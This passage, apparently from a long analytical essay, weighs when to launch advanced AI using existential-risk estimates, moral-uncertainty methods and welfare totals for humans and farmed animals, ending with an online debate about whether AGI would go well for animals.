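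Neither figure counts the harm of extinction to people who have not been born. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of deploying superintelligence against the other existential threats it could help prevent. In that model, accepting a risk of a few percent can easily be rational for humanity, and selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept a higher risk.

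## Counting future generations and extinction risks that do not come from AI

The impersonal view, which also counts future generations, makes a long delay much easier to justify. But a war or pandemic could still cause human extinction in a world that delays advanced AI or never builds it, so the comparison also has to include the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than advanced AI, called background risk here.

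### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many future lives are lost when humanity delays settling space. The Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, a century's delay would mean about 10²³ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion fewer for every second of delay. If computers powered by the stars could run simulated minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

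Bostrom concluded from these numbers that someone who simply adds up everyone's welfare should minimise existential risk and largely ignore speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so settling them a few decades late would lose a tiny share of their potential value, whereas extinction would lose all of it. If a settled future would last a billion years, starting ten million years late would lose 1% of it. Bostrom therefore considers a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk worth a delay of more than ten million years.

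The argument supports delaying advanced AI more strongly than never building it. Bostrom considers an event an existential catastrophe if it permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. If people can't settle other stars without advanced AI, a permanent ban on it would be such a catastrophe.

The argument also works only if future welfare counts nearly as much as present welfare. Bostrom thinks it can still hold with discounting, but only at a tiny rate. At the 3% yearly rate used in the timing models for people alive today, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% would justify a delay of only about five months. In 2003, Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view and described the trade-off between speed and safety that the 2026 timing model quantified.

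### The chance of surviving a century

Let a be the one-off chance that launching advanced AI ends humanity. Let b₀ be the yearly background risk without AI and b₁ the yearly background risk after a successful launch. The chance of surviving T years is

with AI: (1 − a)(1 − b₁)^T

without AI: (1 − b₀)^T.

AI therefore improves the chance of survival if

a < 1 − ((1 − b₀) / (1 − b₁))^T.

If b₀ is 0.1%, b₁ is 0.01% and T is 100 years (all invented values), AI improves the chance of survival when a is below about 8.6%. The table uses an assumed a of 5% today, which ten years of safety work would lower to 2%.

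| Choice | Calculation | Chance of surviving 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never build | 0.999^100 | 90.5% |
| Launch now | 0.95 × 0.9999^100 | 94.1% |
| Launch in ten years | 0.999^10 × 0.98 × 0.9999^90 | 96.2% |

Launching now is better than never launching but worse than waiting. Waiting adds ten years of background risk, which lowers the chance of survival by a little under one percentage point, but the safer launch raises it by about three.

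The 8.6% threshold rises to 59% over 1,000 years, because the dangers of a world without AI have longer to accumulate. Someone who wants to maximize humanity's expected lifespan would accept any risk below 90%, since humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years without AI and 10,000 after a successful launch. The impersonal view is therefore not especially cautious if the only alternative is never to build AI.

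Counting future generations favors waiting until AI is much safer. The formula in Bostrom's 2026 timing model also works for humanity as a whole if background extinction risk replaces the risk of individual death. In the invented example, this lowers the yearly risk from 2.5% to 0.1%. If safety work cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to about 0.85%, compared with 18.6% when only people alive today count.

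| Initial AI risk | Best delay for people alive today | Best delay for humanity's survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Launch now | 17 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 30 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 39 years |

Roughly two billion of the people alive today would die during a 30-year delay.

All these results assume that AI makes the rest of the world safer. It might speed up vaccine development or help governments detect attacks, but it might also help people build weapons. If b₁ were 0.2%, even a perfectly safe launch would lower the chance of surviving the century from 90.5% to 81.9%.

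### Estimates of background risk

Natural disasters contribute very little to the risk of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025) reports an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000. Modern civilisation may be more fragile than scattered bands of hunters were, so this record could understate the current risk, but the risk would have to be hundreds of times higher to approach 0.1% a year.

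Most of the background risk must therefore come from people. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, including one in ten for misaligned AI and one in 30 for engineered pandemics. He put nuclear war and climate change at about one in 1,000 each, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). Without AI, these figures leave a risk of about 7% a century, or somewhat under 0.1% a year. Ord intended his estimates to show only the right order of magnitude.

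The 2022 forecasting tournament produced lower figures. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Subtracting the forecasts for extinction caused by AI leaves a rough estimate of the risk from other causes.

| Forecaster | All causes | AI | Remainder |
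| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ord, next 100 years | 16.7% | 10% | About 7% |
| Experts, by 2100 | 6% | 3% | About 3% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 1% | 0.4% | About 0.6% |

The remainder is also roughly the highest AI risk worth accepting over that period, even if AI removed every other danger. On Ord's figures, AI would lower humanity's chance of surviving the next century. Over two centuries, the threshold would be about 14%, so the same AI would improve humanity's chance of surviving. On the superforecasters' figures, AI would help within this century if it removed at least two-thirds of the other risks. The subtraction is crude because medians don't subtract exactly and the 3% comes only from AI specialists. The AI forecasts also include the possibility that nobody builds such a system, so the risk from actually launching one would be higher.

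Estimates for some individual risks differ even more than the totals do. A commenter on the announcement noted that superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.01% chance of causing extinction, about 330 times lower than Ord's estimate of existential risk from the same source. For nuclear war they gave 0.074%, close to Ord's figure. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

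How a question is asked may affect estimates as much as expertise does. Members of the public who answered in odds put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on practised forecasters, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate by a factor of 1,000.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a mid-2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, bears more directly on whether AI would reduce background risk. It covers catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects a 15% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 and a 10% chance of one related to AI. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert expects a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe, and AI accounts for roughly 30% of the total risk. Both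 sets of answers imply a risk of about 5% from other causes. This is a rough inference from medians, and the threshold is far short of extinction, but the answers give no sign that experts expect rapid AI progress to reduce the risk from other causes.

### High risk makes the future shorter

A high background risk strengthens the case for AI as protection. It also reduces how much future there is to protect, as the philosopher David Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose each century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

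v(1 − r) / r.

The future is worth nearly a thousand centuries like ours if the risk of extinction is 0.1% per century, but only four if the risk is 20%. At 20%, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth five years. Bostrom valued a one-point reduction at ten million years because he assumed that a civilisation that escapes the danger would last for billions of years.

The result doesn't change much if later centuries are assumed to be better than ours. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, cutting a 20% risk to 18% is still worth only half a century at today's value. If the second is instead worth four times as much, the third nine times, and so on, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries.

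The stakes become enormous again if the danger is temporary. Writers who think it is call the present a "time of perils", which will end once humanity learns to control its technology. The table gives Thorstad's figures for the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
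| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The invented b₁ of 0.01% a year is about 1% a century, which matches the top row. So even an AI that cut background risk tenfold would leave the future far short of astronomical value.

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall far enough. An economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that it could, because richer societies should spend more on safety as they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad objects that the worst dangers come from new technology rather than from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one towards it. Each country also has a reason to leave paying for safety to others.

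In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility most relevant here, that AI itself might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks. Anyone who expects this should think that never building AI would lose nearly the whole future, and that a 30-year delay would be a small loss in exchange for a safer launch. Someone who expects the risks to continue should put a much lower value on humanity's survival, and the interests of future people may then no longer far outweigh those of people alive now. According to a summary, Thorstad's *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* makes a related argument that leading models leave out morally relevant quantities and so overstate, by many orders of magnitude, the value of reducing risk.

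### Whether survival would be good

The survival figures also treat every future without extinction as equally good. MacAskill's *Better Futures* argues that most would fall far short of the best. Jacy Anthis asks in *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022) whether they would be good at all.

Anthis gives arguments for expecting the far future to be good and for expecting it to be bad. Violence, disease and poverty have declined, people seem to want good more often than harm, and technology gives them more power to get what they want. But people have often mistreated those who can't defend themselves, and the far future may contain vast numbers of digital minds with no political power. Their owners might make them suffer as workers, as experimental subjects or for entertainment. A ruler might threaten to torture simulated copies of a rival. Bad outcomes may also be easier to produce than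 good ones, because a good life needs many things to go right at once.

Anthis scored the arguments and combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages show how often each result occurred when one person's scores were combined in different ways, so they are not probabilities of good and bad futures. Anthis recommends being very skeptical of all such estimates.

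If surviving futures were on average worse than extinction, the ranking in the survival table would reverse. Never building AI would be best, because it gives the lowest chance of survival, and the careful launch after ten years would be worst. If the futures that follow an immediate launch were just 4% less valuable on average than those without AI, launching now would no longer beat never launching.

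If humans went extinct, wild animals would probably remain on Earth, and other civilisations may exist elsewhere. Misaligned AI might also spread through space, possibly creating minds that can suffer or be happy. The value of human survival is therefore the difference in value between a future with people and whatever would take its place.

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz had already answered much of this pessimism in *The Expected Value of Extinction Risk Reduction Is Positive* (2018). They argue that most people care at least a little about the welfare of others, and that far richer descendants could act on this concern with little sacrifice. Survivors could also decide later, with better knowledge, not to settle space, whereas extinction can't be undone. They might even relieve suffering that would exist without them.

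Their point about deciding later is weaker if advanced AI arrives early. As Anthis notes, AI could lock in the values of whoever controls it, so that later generations could not change course. Even without a lock-in, the people who could stop an abuse may be the ones who benefit from it. Other critics doubt that happiness can make up for extreme suffering. They would refuse a week of the worst possible torture no matter how much happiness followed, and they think a future containing such suffering can be bad however many happy people it has. Taken strictly, this view implies that nearly any long future would be bad, and that the present is bad too. Most people will see that as a reason to reject it.

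Counting arguments or possible futures can't settle whether survival is better than extinction, because a few extreme outcomes could outweigh all the others. If 60% of futures were worth −1 and 40% were worth +10, the average would be +3.4 even though most futures were bad. People are probably more likely to use advanced technology to create happiness on a vast scale than to create misery for its own sake, which favours a positive average. The main reason for doubt is that threats and indifference could produce vast misery even if nobody valued it. On balance, survival looks better than extinction, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

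### When the two views conflict

If AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the person-affecting view favours launching in eight months, while the impersonal view favours launching in 30 years. Many people find both views partly convincing, and philosophers have proposed methods for choosing under this kind of moral uncertainty.

One method for making decisions under moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. A person scores each option according to each moral view, multiplies each score by the probability that the view is correct, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

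In the basic timing model, launching after eight months instead of 30 years gives people alive today an average of about 440 extra years each, or 3.6 trillion years in total. But waiting 30 years raises humanity's chance of surviving the century by about 15 percentage points. If a surviving humanity would consist of 10 billion people at a time for a million years, those 15 points are worth 1,500 trillion years of life. Waiting then has the higher total for anyone who thinks the impersonal view has more than about a 0.24% chance of being correct.

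This sum treats a year of life on one view as equal to a year on the other, but nothing in either view justifies that comparison. Another method scales the scores so that the gap between the two options is equally large on both views. The person would then follow whichever view seemed more probable. Someone who gave the impersonal view a 1% chance would wait 30 years under the first method and launch in eight months under the second.

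Bostrom and Ord have suggested a different method, the moral parliament. Someone unsure which moral view is right imagines a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. A parliament of 60 person-affecting delegates and 40 impersonal ones might settle on the 11-year delay, which reduces the life expectancy of people alive today by about a tenth. The person-affecting delegates might accept a longer delay in return for a large research programme on ageing. The method doesn't require converting one view's values into another's, and an improbable view can't determine the outcome merely because its stakes are enormous.

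But the result depends on the rules of the parliament, especially on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. If AI developers would launch at once without an agreement, the 60 person-affecting delegates could get most of what they want without a deal, and the other 40 would have to settle for a short delay. If nobody could launch without an agreement, the 60 would have to concede many more years of delay. Neither moral view determines which of these should be the default.

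## Adding up the welfare of humans and farmed animals

The totals so far have counted only people, and government analyses mostly do the same. *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions* (Dusel and Wieck, 2025) reports that for most policies, analysts either ignore the effects on animals or count them only by their value to people, such as what citizens would pay for better treatment of livestock. A baseline that includes animals for their own sake needs an estimate of their welfare on the same scale used for people.

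### How the sum works

In 2023, Kyle Fish, who later became Anthropic's first researcher on the welfare of AI systems, estimated the combined welfare of humans and the most common farmed animals for each year from 1961 to 2021. For each species,

total welfare = number alive × welfare range × average welfare.

The first factor is the number alive at one time, not the number slaughtered in a year. The welfare range is the distance between an animal's best and worst states divided by the same distance for a human, so the human range is 1. Average welfare runs from −1 (the worst state the species can feel) to 1 (the best), with 0 as neutral. One unit of the total is therefore one human living for a year in the best state a human can feel.

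Each species' total welfare is its population times its welfare range times its average welfare. In 1961 there were about 3.1 billion people, with a welfare range of 1 and an average welfare that Fish put at 0.4, so their total was 3.1 × 1 × 0.4 = +1.2 billion units. There were also 3.9 billion chickens. Fish's inputs give them a welfare range of 0.332 and an average welfare of −0.5, so their total was 3.9 × 0.332 × −0.5 = −0.6 billion. By 2021 there were 7.9 billion people with an average welfare of 0.6, for a total of +4.7 billion. Fish counted 31.6 billion chickens that year, for a total of −5.2 billion, so on these inputs chickens alone more than offset all human welfare.

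With the other species included, Fish's total was positive and fairly stable for about the first 20 years, then fell below zero and continued to fall at an increasing rate. Growth in animal numbers drives the decline, because Fish held the average welfare of each farmed species constant. He considers this assumption cautious, since the spread of factory farming has probably made animals' lives worse. He describes the exercise as quick and rough. It uses single estimates instead of ranges, and it leaves out farmed insects as well as wild animals, whose inclusion could reverse the result.

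### Newer counts

The table repeats the calculation with more recent numbers. The counts of fish, shrimp and insects come from a forecast by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders. The welfare inputs are Fish's, with two exceptions. All fish get the lower figure he used for salmon. Insects, which he left out, get the estimate for black soldier flies and the same average welfare as shrimp.

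| Group | Alive at one time (billions) | Welfare range | Average welfare | Total (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 8.1 | 1 | 0.6 | +4.9 |
| Chickens | 24 | 0.332 | −0.5 | −4.0 |
| Pigs | 1.0 | 0.515 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Cattle, buffalo, sheep and goats | 3.9 | 0.332 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Farmed fish | 223 | 0.056 | −0.44 | −5.5 |
| Farmed shrimp | 230 | 0.031 | −0.4 | −2.9 |
| Farmed insects | 38 | 0.013 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
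| All | | | | −8.1 |

Even the counts are uncertain. Rethink Priorities gives 90% intervals of 180 to 265 billion for fish, 150 to 370 billion for shrimp and 4 to 255 billion for insects. Estimates differ even for chickens, which governments collect figures on. The discussion under *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* compares two estimates of the number of broilers (chickens raised for meat) alive at one time, 10.1 billion and 18.8 billion, both based on data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). With about 76 billion slaughtered a year, the lower figure implies that a broiler lives about 48 days and the higher one 90. Broilers on intensive farms live six or seven weeks, which favours the lower figure. Using it would remove 8.7 billion chickens from the table and raise the total by 1.4 billion.

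The table also leaves out ducks, of which farmers slaughtered 4.2 billion in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*. But some farmed animals may have decent lives. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory farmed* estimates that 74% of land livestock, or about 23 billion animals at any time, live on factory farms. If the remaining quarter had neutral lives, the total for land animals would rise from −4.4 billion to −3.3 billion. None of these corrections would bring the overall total close to zero.

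### A trend instead of a fixed number

The number of farmed animals is rising, so the no-AI path for animals differs from today's world. Between 2023 and 2033, Rethink Priorities expects the number alive at one time to grow by 15% for broilers, 16% for fish and 73% for shrimp. It expects farmed insects to increase elevenfold to 417 billion, with an interval from 112 billion to 1.7 trillion. Where the number falls in that range depends mostly on whether insect farms become profitable.

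The forecast stops in 2033, so the table's two figures for 2050 are extrapolations. In the first, animal farming stops growing in 2033. In the second, the numbers of chickens, fish and shrimp keep growing at the same rate until 2050, but insects stay at their 2033 level, because growing elevenfold per decade for another 17 years would bring them to an implausible 24 trillion. In both, the numbers of pigs, cattle, sheep and goats stay constant throughout, the human population reaches 9.7 billion, and average human welfare keeps rising at the rate Fish assumed, reaching 0.73.

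| Total welfare (billions) | Recent | 2033 | 2050, growth stops in 2033 | 2050, growth continues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | +4.9 | +5.7 | +7.1 | +7.1 |
| Land animals | −4.4 | −5.0 | −5.0 | −6.2 |
| Fish | −5.5 | −6.4 | −6.4 | −8.2 |
| Shrimp | −2.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 | −12.6 |
| Insects | −0.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| All | −8.1 | −12.8 | −11.4 | −22.1 |

Much of the decline comes from shrimp and insects, the animals researchers know least about. *The scale of animal agriculture* applies the silkworm estimate to farmed fly larvae, giving them a welfare range of 0.002 instead of 0.013. Adopting that figure alone would shrink the insects' total in 2033 from −2.2 billion to −0.3 billion.

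### Where the welfare ranges come from

Nobody can directly measure how intense a chicken's pain is, so Rethink Priorities started from theories about what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping an animal learn or compare very different options. If one of these theories is right, animals that learn and choose in more complex ways may also feel more intensely. The researchers listed about 100 traits that could indicate such differences and searched the scientific literature for evidence of each in 11 farmed species. One trait is reversal learning, the ability to stop doing something that used to bring a reward and switch to something else.

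The researchers used several models to turn the traits into scores, then combined the results in simulations. They gave some weight to the possibility that some animals experience more in each second than humans do, because those animals can see a light flicker at speeds where humans see it as steady. They also multiplied each estimate by the probability that the species feels anything at all.

The table shows the results for five species. Its last column gives average estimates from the project's 2024 book, edited by the philosopher Bob Fischer and published by Oxford University Press.

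| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Book |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.44 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.40 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 0.24 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.08 or 0.27 |
| Black soldier flies | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | 0.073 |

Readers of the book have quoted both shrimp figures. Fischer says that Rethink Priorities now endorses only the book's figures. The basic method has not changed, but the estimate for carp almost tripled and the one for flies rose more than fivefold. With the book's ranges, and the carp range applied to all fish, the total for humans and farmed animals falls from −8.1 billion to between −32 billion and −50 billion, depending on which shrimp figure is right.

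A chicken's range of 0.332 compares how intense its feelings can get at a given moment with how intense a human's can get. It doesn't account for length of life, so it doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person. An animal with a range of 0.5 that lives for 10 years has a sixteenth of the lifetime capacity of a human who lives for 80.

Rethink Priorities' scale is also an imperfect fit for Fish's calculation. Its top level for humans, 1, is the average welfare of a person in full health, and most people would presumably score well above 0.6. But even if every person scored 1, the total in the first table would still be −4.9 billion.

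### What would change the sign

| Change to the inputs | Total (billions) |
| --- | --- |
| None | −8.1 |
| Chickens' welfare range ten times smaller | −4.5 |
| Every animal's welfare range three times smaller | +0.5 |
| Every animal's welfare range ten times smaller | +3.6 |
| Neutral point 0.2 lower for every species | −0.5 |
| Neutral point 0.2 higher for every species | −15.7 |

Chickens affect the total less than they did in Fish's version because the newer counts include so many fish and shrimp. The total stays negative even if chickens are given zero weight. But it would be zero if all the animals' ranges were too high by a factor of 2.7, and the percentiles above allow for much larger errors than that. Shrimp alone contribute zero at their 5th percentile and −106 billion at their 95th.

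The neutral point matters about as much. If life becomes worth living at a level 0.2 lower than Fish assumed, for both people and animals, a chicken's average rises from −0.5 to −0.3, a person's rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the total almost reaches zero. The formula also assumes that the neutral point lies halfway between the best and worst states. If a chicken's welfare could vary between −9 and +1 instead of between −5 and +5, the range would still be 10, but a chicken halfway between neutral and the worst state would be at −4.5 instead of −2.5. Chickens' total would then be 80% worse.

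Counting neurons gives a very different answer. A chicken has about 200 million and a human more than 80 billion, which would make a chicken's welfare range about 0.0025. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* uses this approach and finds that humans outweigh all farmed animals by 30 to 1. The animals' suffering would then have to be at least 40 times as intense as average human happiness to make the total negative. Rethink Priorities doubts that neuron counts can serve as the only measure, and nobody has shown that pain grows in proportion to them. The welfare range could instead be the animal's share of human neurons raised to some power, though no experiment has established which power is right. A power of 1 gives a chicken 0.0025, while a power of 0.19 gives it 0.32 and comes close to the book's estimates for most species.

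### Are the inputs more than guesses?

In the discussion of Fish's estimate, one critic argued that the welfare figures are essentially made up, because researchers don't know what evidence would show how chickens' unhappiness compares with people's happiness, so nothing narrows the range of plausible answers. The critic thought Fish should have concluded that nobody knows whether the total is positive or negative. The critic also questioned the assumed rise in human welfare from 0.4 to 0.6, because happiness researchers disagree about whether economic growth has made people report being happier.

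Other estimates of average welfare support the complaint. One method adds up the hours an animal spends in pain of different intensities. On a scale where 1 is a year of fully happy life, it gives −2.27 for a broiler on a conventional farm and −0.16 for one under reformed standards. Fish's −0.5 lies between them. The results depend heavily on how many hours of mild pain are treated as equal to an hour of agony, and surveys of academics and of animal advocates have produced answers that differ by orders of magnitude.

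In the discussion, Fish defended the welfare ranges only as the best available and agreed that they don't support confident conclusions. Where the original estimate relied on his own judgement, he had tried to err toward underestimating animal suffering. That helps if the errors are modest, but the welfare ranges could still be off by a factor of three.

Assuming hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, could by itself account for an error of that size. Many philosophers think that friendship, knowledge and achievement also count, and people seem to have more access to these than chickens do. Rethink Priorities estimates that rejecting hedonism would cut the animals' figures by about two-thirds, and not by much more, since pleasure and pain also matter a great deal on most other theories. A cut of two-thirds makes little difference to a donor choosing between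 charities. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy once estimated that campaigns to improve conditions on chicken farms would do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best health charities if a year of a chicken's life counted as much as a year of a person's. But the same cut changes the total in the table from −8.1 billion to +0.5 billion. Dusel and Wieck also describe the opposite objection, that hedonism favours humans because mental states may matter more to us than to other species.

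### Who does the weighing

Jeff Kaufman, a writer on effective altruism, suspects that few people study the moral weight of animals in depth unless they already care about animals unusually strongly. Working with others who do may strengthen their views further. Kaufman predicts that researchers chosen without regard to their views on animals would arrive at much lower moral weights. He found that global welfare in Fish's calculation was roughly flat over the period if he divided the animals' moral weights by three, and rose if he divided them by ten.

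Peter Wildeford, then co-chief executive of Rethink Priorities, replied that he had at first valued a year of human life at about 300 times a year of a chicken's life, assuming chickens are sentient. After reading his organisation's research, he lowered the figure to about three. Fischer said he had written a book criticising arguments for veganism, but still found it hard to justify very low figures for animals if only pleasure and pain count.

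Others questioned whether the general public is a neutral starting point, since most people eat animals and so have a reason to think that animals matter little. Survey results also differ. In two informal online surveys, the median respondent considered roughly 500 or 1,000 chickens equal in moral value to one person, while in a representative survey of Belgian adults, most respondents thought a bird's welfare range was as wide as a human's. Different questions may explain part of the gap, because how much an animal can suffer is separate from how much its suffering should count.

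Kaufman's suspicion is reasonable, and Wildeford's change of mind is only weak evidence against it, since he came to agree with his own staff. But we can't tell how wrong the figures are just from knowing that the researchers may be biased. The best test is the one Kaufman proposes, in which sceptics produce their own estimates and then work through the differences with Rethink Priorities. Until someone does this, dividing the figures by three or ten is no better supported than using the original ones.

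### Higher moral status for humans

Some philosophers hold that a person's suffering matters more than a chicken's even when the two suffer equally, a view called hierarchicalism. Shelly Kagan, its best-known defender, bases moral status on mental capacities such as planning for the future and having complex preferences. Rethink Priorities assumes the opposite view, unitarianism, which holds that equal amounts of welfare count equally no matter whose they are.

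Hierarchicalism applies an extra multiplier to each animal's weight. If an animal's welfare counts a tenth as much as the same amount of human welfare, a chicken's weight falls from 0.332 to 0.033. In the first table, a moderate form of the view is enough to make the total positive, since this happens once the multiplier is below about 0.37.

Rethink Priorities regards hierarchicalism as very hard to defend. If capacities determine status, some severely disabled people would seem to have a lower status than other people, and a being with much greater capacities than ours would have a higher status than any of us. Defenders can reply that status depends on belonging to a species whose members typically have certain capacities, but then they need to explain why other members' abilities should affect how much an individual's pain counts. Hierarchicalism also risks counting humans' richer mental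 capacities twice, because these have already raised the human welfare range.

These objections make hierarchicalism uncomfortable to hold, but they don't refute it. Fischer defends a form of it in another book, even though he led the project that assumed it was false. People who hold the view can also accept all the figures for animal suffering. They can agree that a battery hen is miserable and still reject the claim that the misery of hens outweighs the happiness of people.

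### What a negative total means for judging AI

If today's total is negative, a future can be better than today and still be bad. For example, a future at −5 billion would be 3.1 billion better than today's −8.1 billion. Today's total for people alone is +4.9 billion, so including animals makes "better than now" a much lower standard.

The trend lowers the no-AI path further. If a future with advanced AI reaches −12 billion in 2050, it will be 3.9 billion worse than today. Compared with the no-AI path, it will be 0.6 billion worse if animal farming stops growing in 2033 but 10.1 billion better if growth continues. Uncertainty about shrimp farming alone is large enough to change whether the future with AI counts as better or worse.

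A negative total does not by itself count for or against AI. If AI had no effect on farming, the animals' total would be the same in both futures, and the comparison would depend only on AI's effect on people. A negative total also does not settle whether human extinction would be good or bad, and Fish denies drawing any conclusion about that.

Including animals increases the value of changing the trend. In the extrapolation where animal farming keeps growing, raising every person's welfare in 2050 from 0.73 to the highest possible level would add 2.6 billion units, while stopping that growth in 2033 would add 10.7 billion. If the estimates of animals' welfare ranges are ten times too high, stopping the growth would add only 1.1 billion, less than the gain from helping people. Fish worries most that current practices could become permanent. On Fish's inputs, technology that only speeds up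 the present course would make total welfare worse sooner, even while people's lives kept improving.

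## What advanced AI would change for animals

From 23 to 29 March 2026, members of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, debated the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll probably go well for animals". *Announcing: AGI & Animals Debate Week* defined "probably" as a 70% chance. Members voted on a sliding scale. Steven Rouk, who voted, described the result as a slight majority for disagreement, with clusters at "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree" and a large gap at "mostly agree".

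### Better than which world?

*AGI & Animals* (Tremlett, 2026), the thread that hosted the debate, left "goes well" undefined, so voters supplied their own baselines. Federica Monte considered using today's world as the baseline and pointed out that this would be a low standard, since a slightly less cramped cage would count as going well for a hen on a factory farm. Tristan Katz compared the future with AI to what would happen without it. On that baseline, an AI that fixed today's values in place would be very bad if people would otherwise have gradually come to care more about animals, but it would seem less bad if the movement to help wild animals would have failed anyway. Another voter asked only whether animals would be better off than if they were extinct, and answered "probably yes".

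The earlier estimate put farmed animals' total welfare at −13 billion units today and −29 billion in 2050 if farming keeps growing. Suppose the 2050 total would be −10 billion with advanced AI, and that slow moral progress without AI would halve today's total to −6.5 billion. The outcome with AI would then be better than today's level or continued growth in farming, but worse than slow moral progress.

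| Baseline | Farmed animals' total (billions) | Effect of the AI future (−10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today's farms | −13 | +3 |
| 2050, farming keeps growing | −29 | +19 |
| 2050, slow moral progress | −6.5 | −3.5 |
| A world without humans | 0 | −10 |

Some voters also set a higher standard for animals than for people. Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the research group Wild Animal Initiative, counted AI as going well for humans if it leaves them no worse off than now. For animals, he required a clear improvement on today and more enjoyment than suffering overall. He put the chance of AI meeting that standard for animals at about 30%, assuming it goes well for humans.

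The votes are hard to interpret as probabilities. Michael Dickens thought there was about a 70% chance that AI would go well for animals, but because the motion already contained a 70% threshold, he concluded that he belonged in the exact middle of the scale.

### Common causes and borrowed credit

Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities distinguished two readings of the motion. On the causal reading, whatever makes AI go well for humans also makes it go well for animals. Wildeford doubted this, because developers will probably align AI with the human values of the 2020s, and what happens to animals would then depend on how those values change. On the evidential reading, a good outcome for humans is only a sign of a good outcome for animals. A world where people flourish has probably had enormous economic growth and technical progress, which would tend to make factory farming uncompetitive.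 Wildeford was more hopeful on this reading and voted near the middle.

The causal reading matters more to anyone deciding what to work on. Aidan Kankyoku proposed asking whether efforts to align AI with human interests will take care of animals, or whether animals need separate efforts. Knowing only that good outcomes for humans and for animals are correlated isn't enough to answer that question.

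Jim Buhler objected to one common argument, that AI aligned with human interests would replace farmed animals with something better. If the alternative is a misaligned AI that kills or disempowers humanity, farming probably ends then too. Buhler concluded that AI safety can't be credited with ending farming when farming exists only because humans survive.

If people stay in charge and end farming after 30 years, animals go through 30 more years of farming than they would after an immediate AI takeover, or about 390 billion units at today's rate. That is still 70 fewer years than on a no-AI path where farming would have lasted a century. Buhler is therefore right about safety work if it prevents takeover, but advanced AI as a whole could still be better for animals than no AI.

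### Automated farms

In Tremlett's *AGI & Animals Symposium* (2026), a live discussion, Hannah McKay of Rethink Priorities listed ways human prosperity might benefit animals. People might widen their moral concern as they grow more secure, spend more on animals, invent substitutes for meat or build better institutions. AI might also come to care about animals through its own reasoning. Each of these has a counterpart that would make things worse for animals, and both kinds of effect have already appeared on farms.

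Lewis Bollard described early uses of AI on farms in *What could AI mean for animals?*, a newsletter essay from about 2023. One company's software listened for chickens' distress calls, and another's prompted sows to move when they were about to crush their piglets. But Microsoft's farm software had helped a shrimp producer raise its output per acre by 50%, presumably by crowding the animals more. Bollard expected uses that raise output to predominate in the near term, because the meat industry has quickly adopted technologies that increase output, such as antibiotics, and has largely shunned those that only improve welfare.

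Better monitoring can increase total suffering even while it improves each animal's life. If a farm uses it to keep 50% more shrimp, and each shrimp's life becomes 20% less bad, total suffering rises by 20%. Each life would have to become a third less bad to keep the total constant. Monte feared that AI could detect disease early enough for farmers to pack animals in at densities that would now kill them.

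### Cultivated meat

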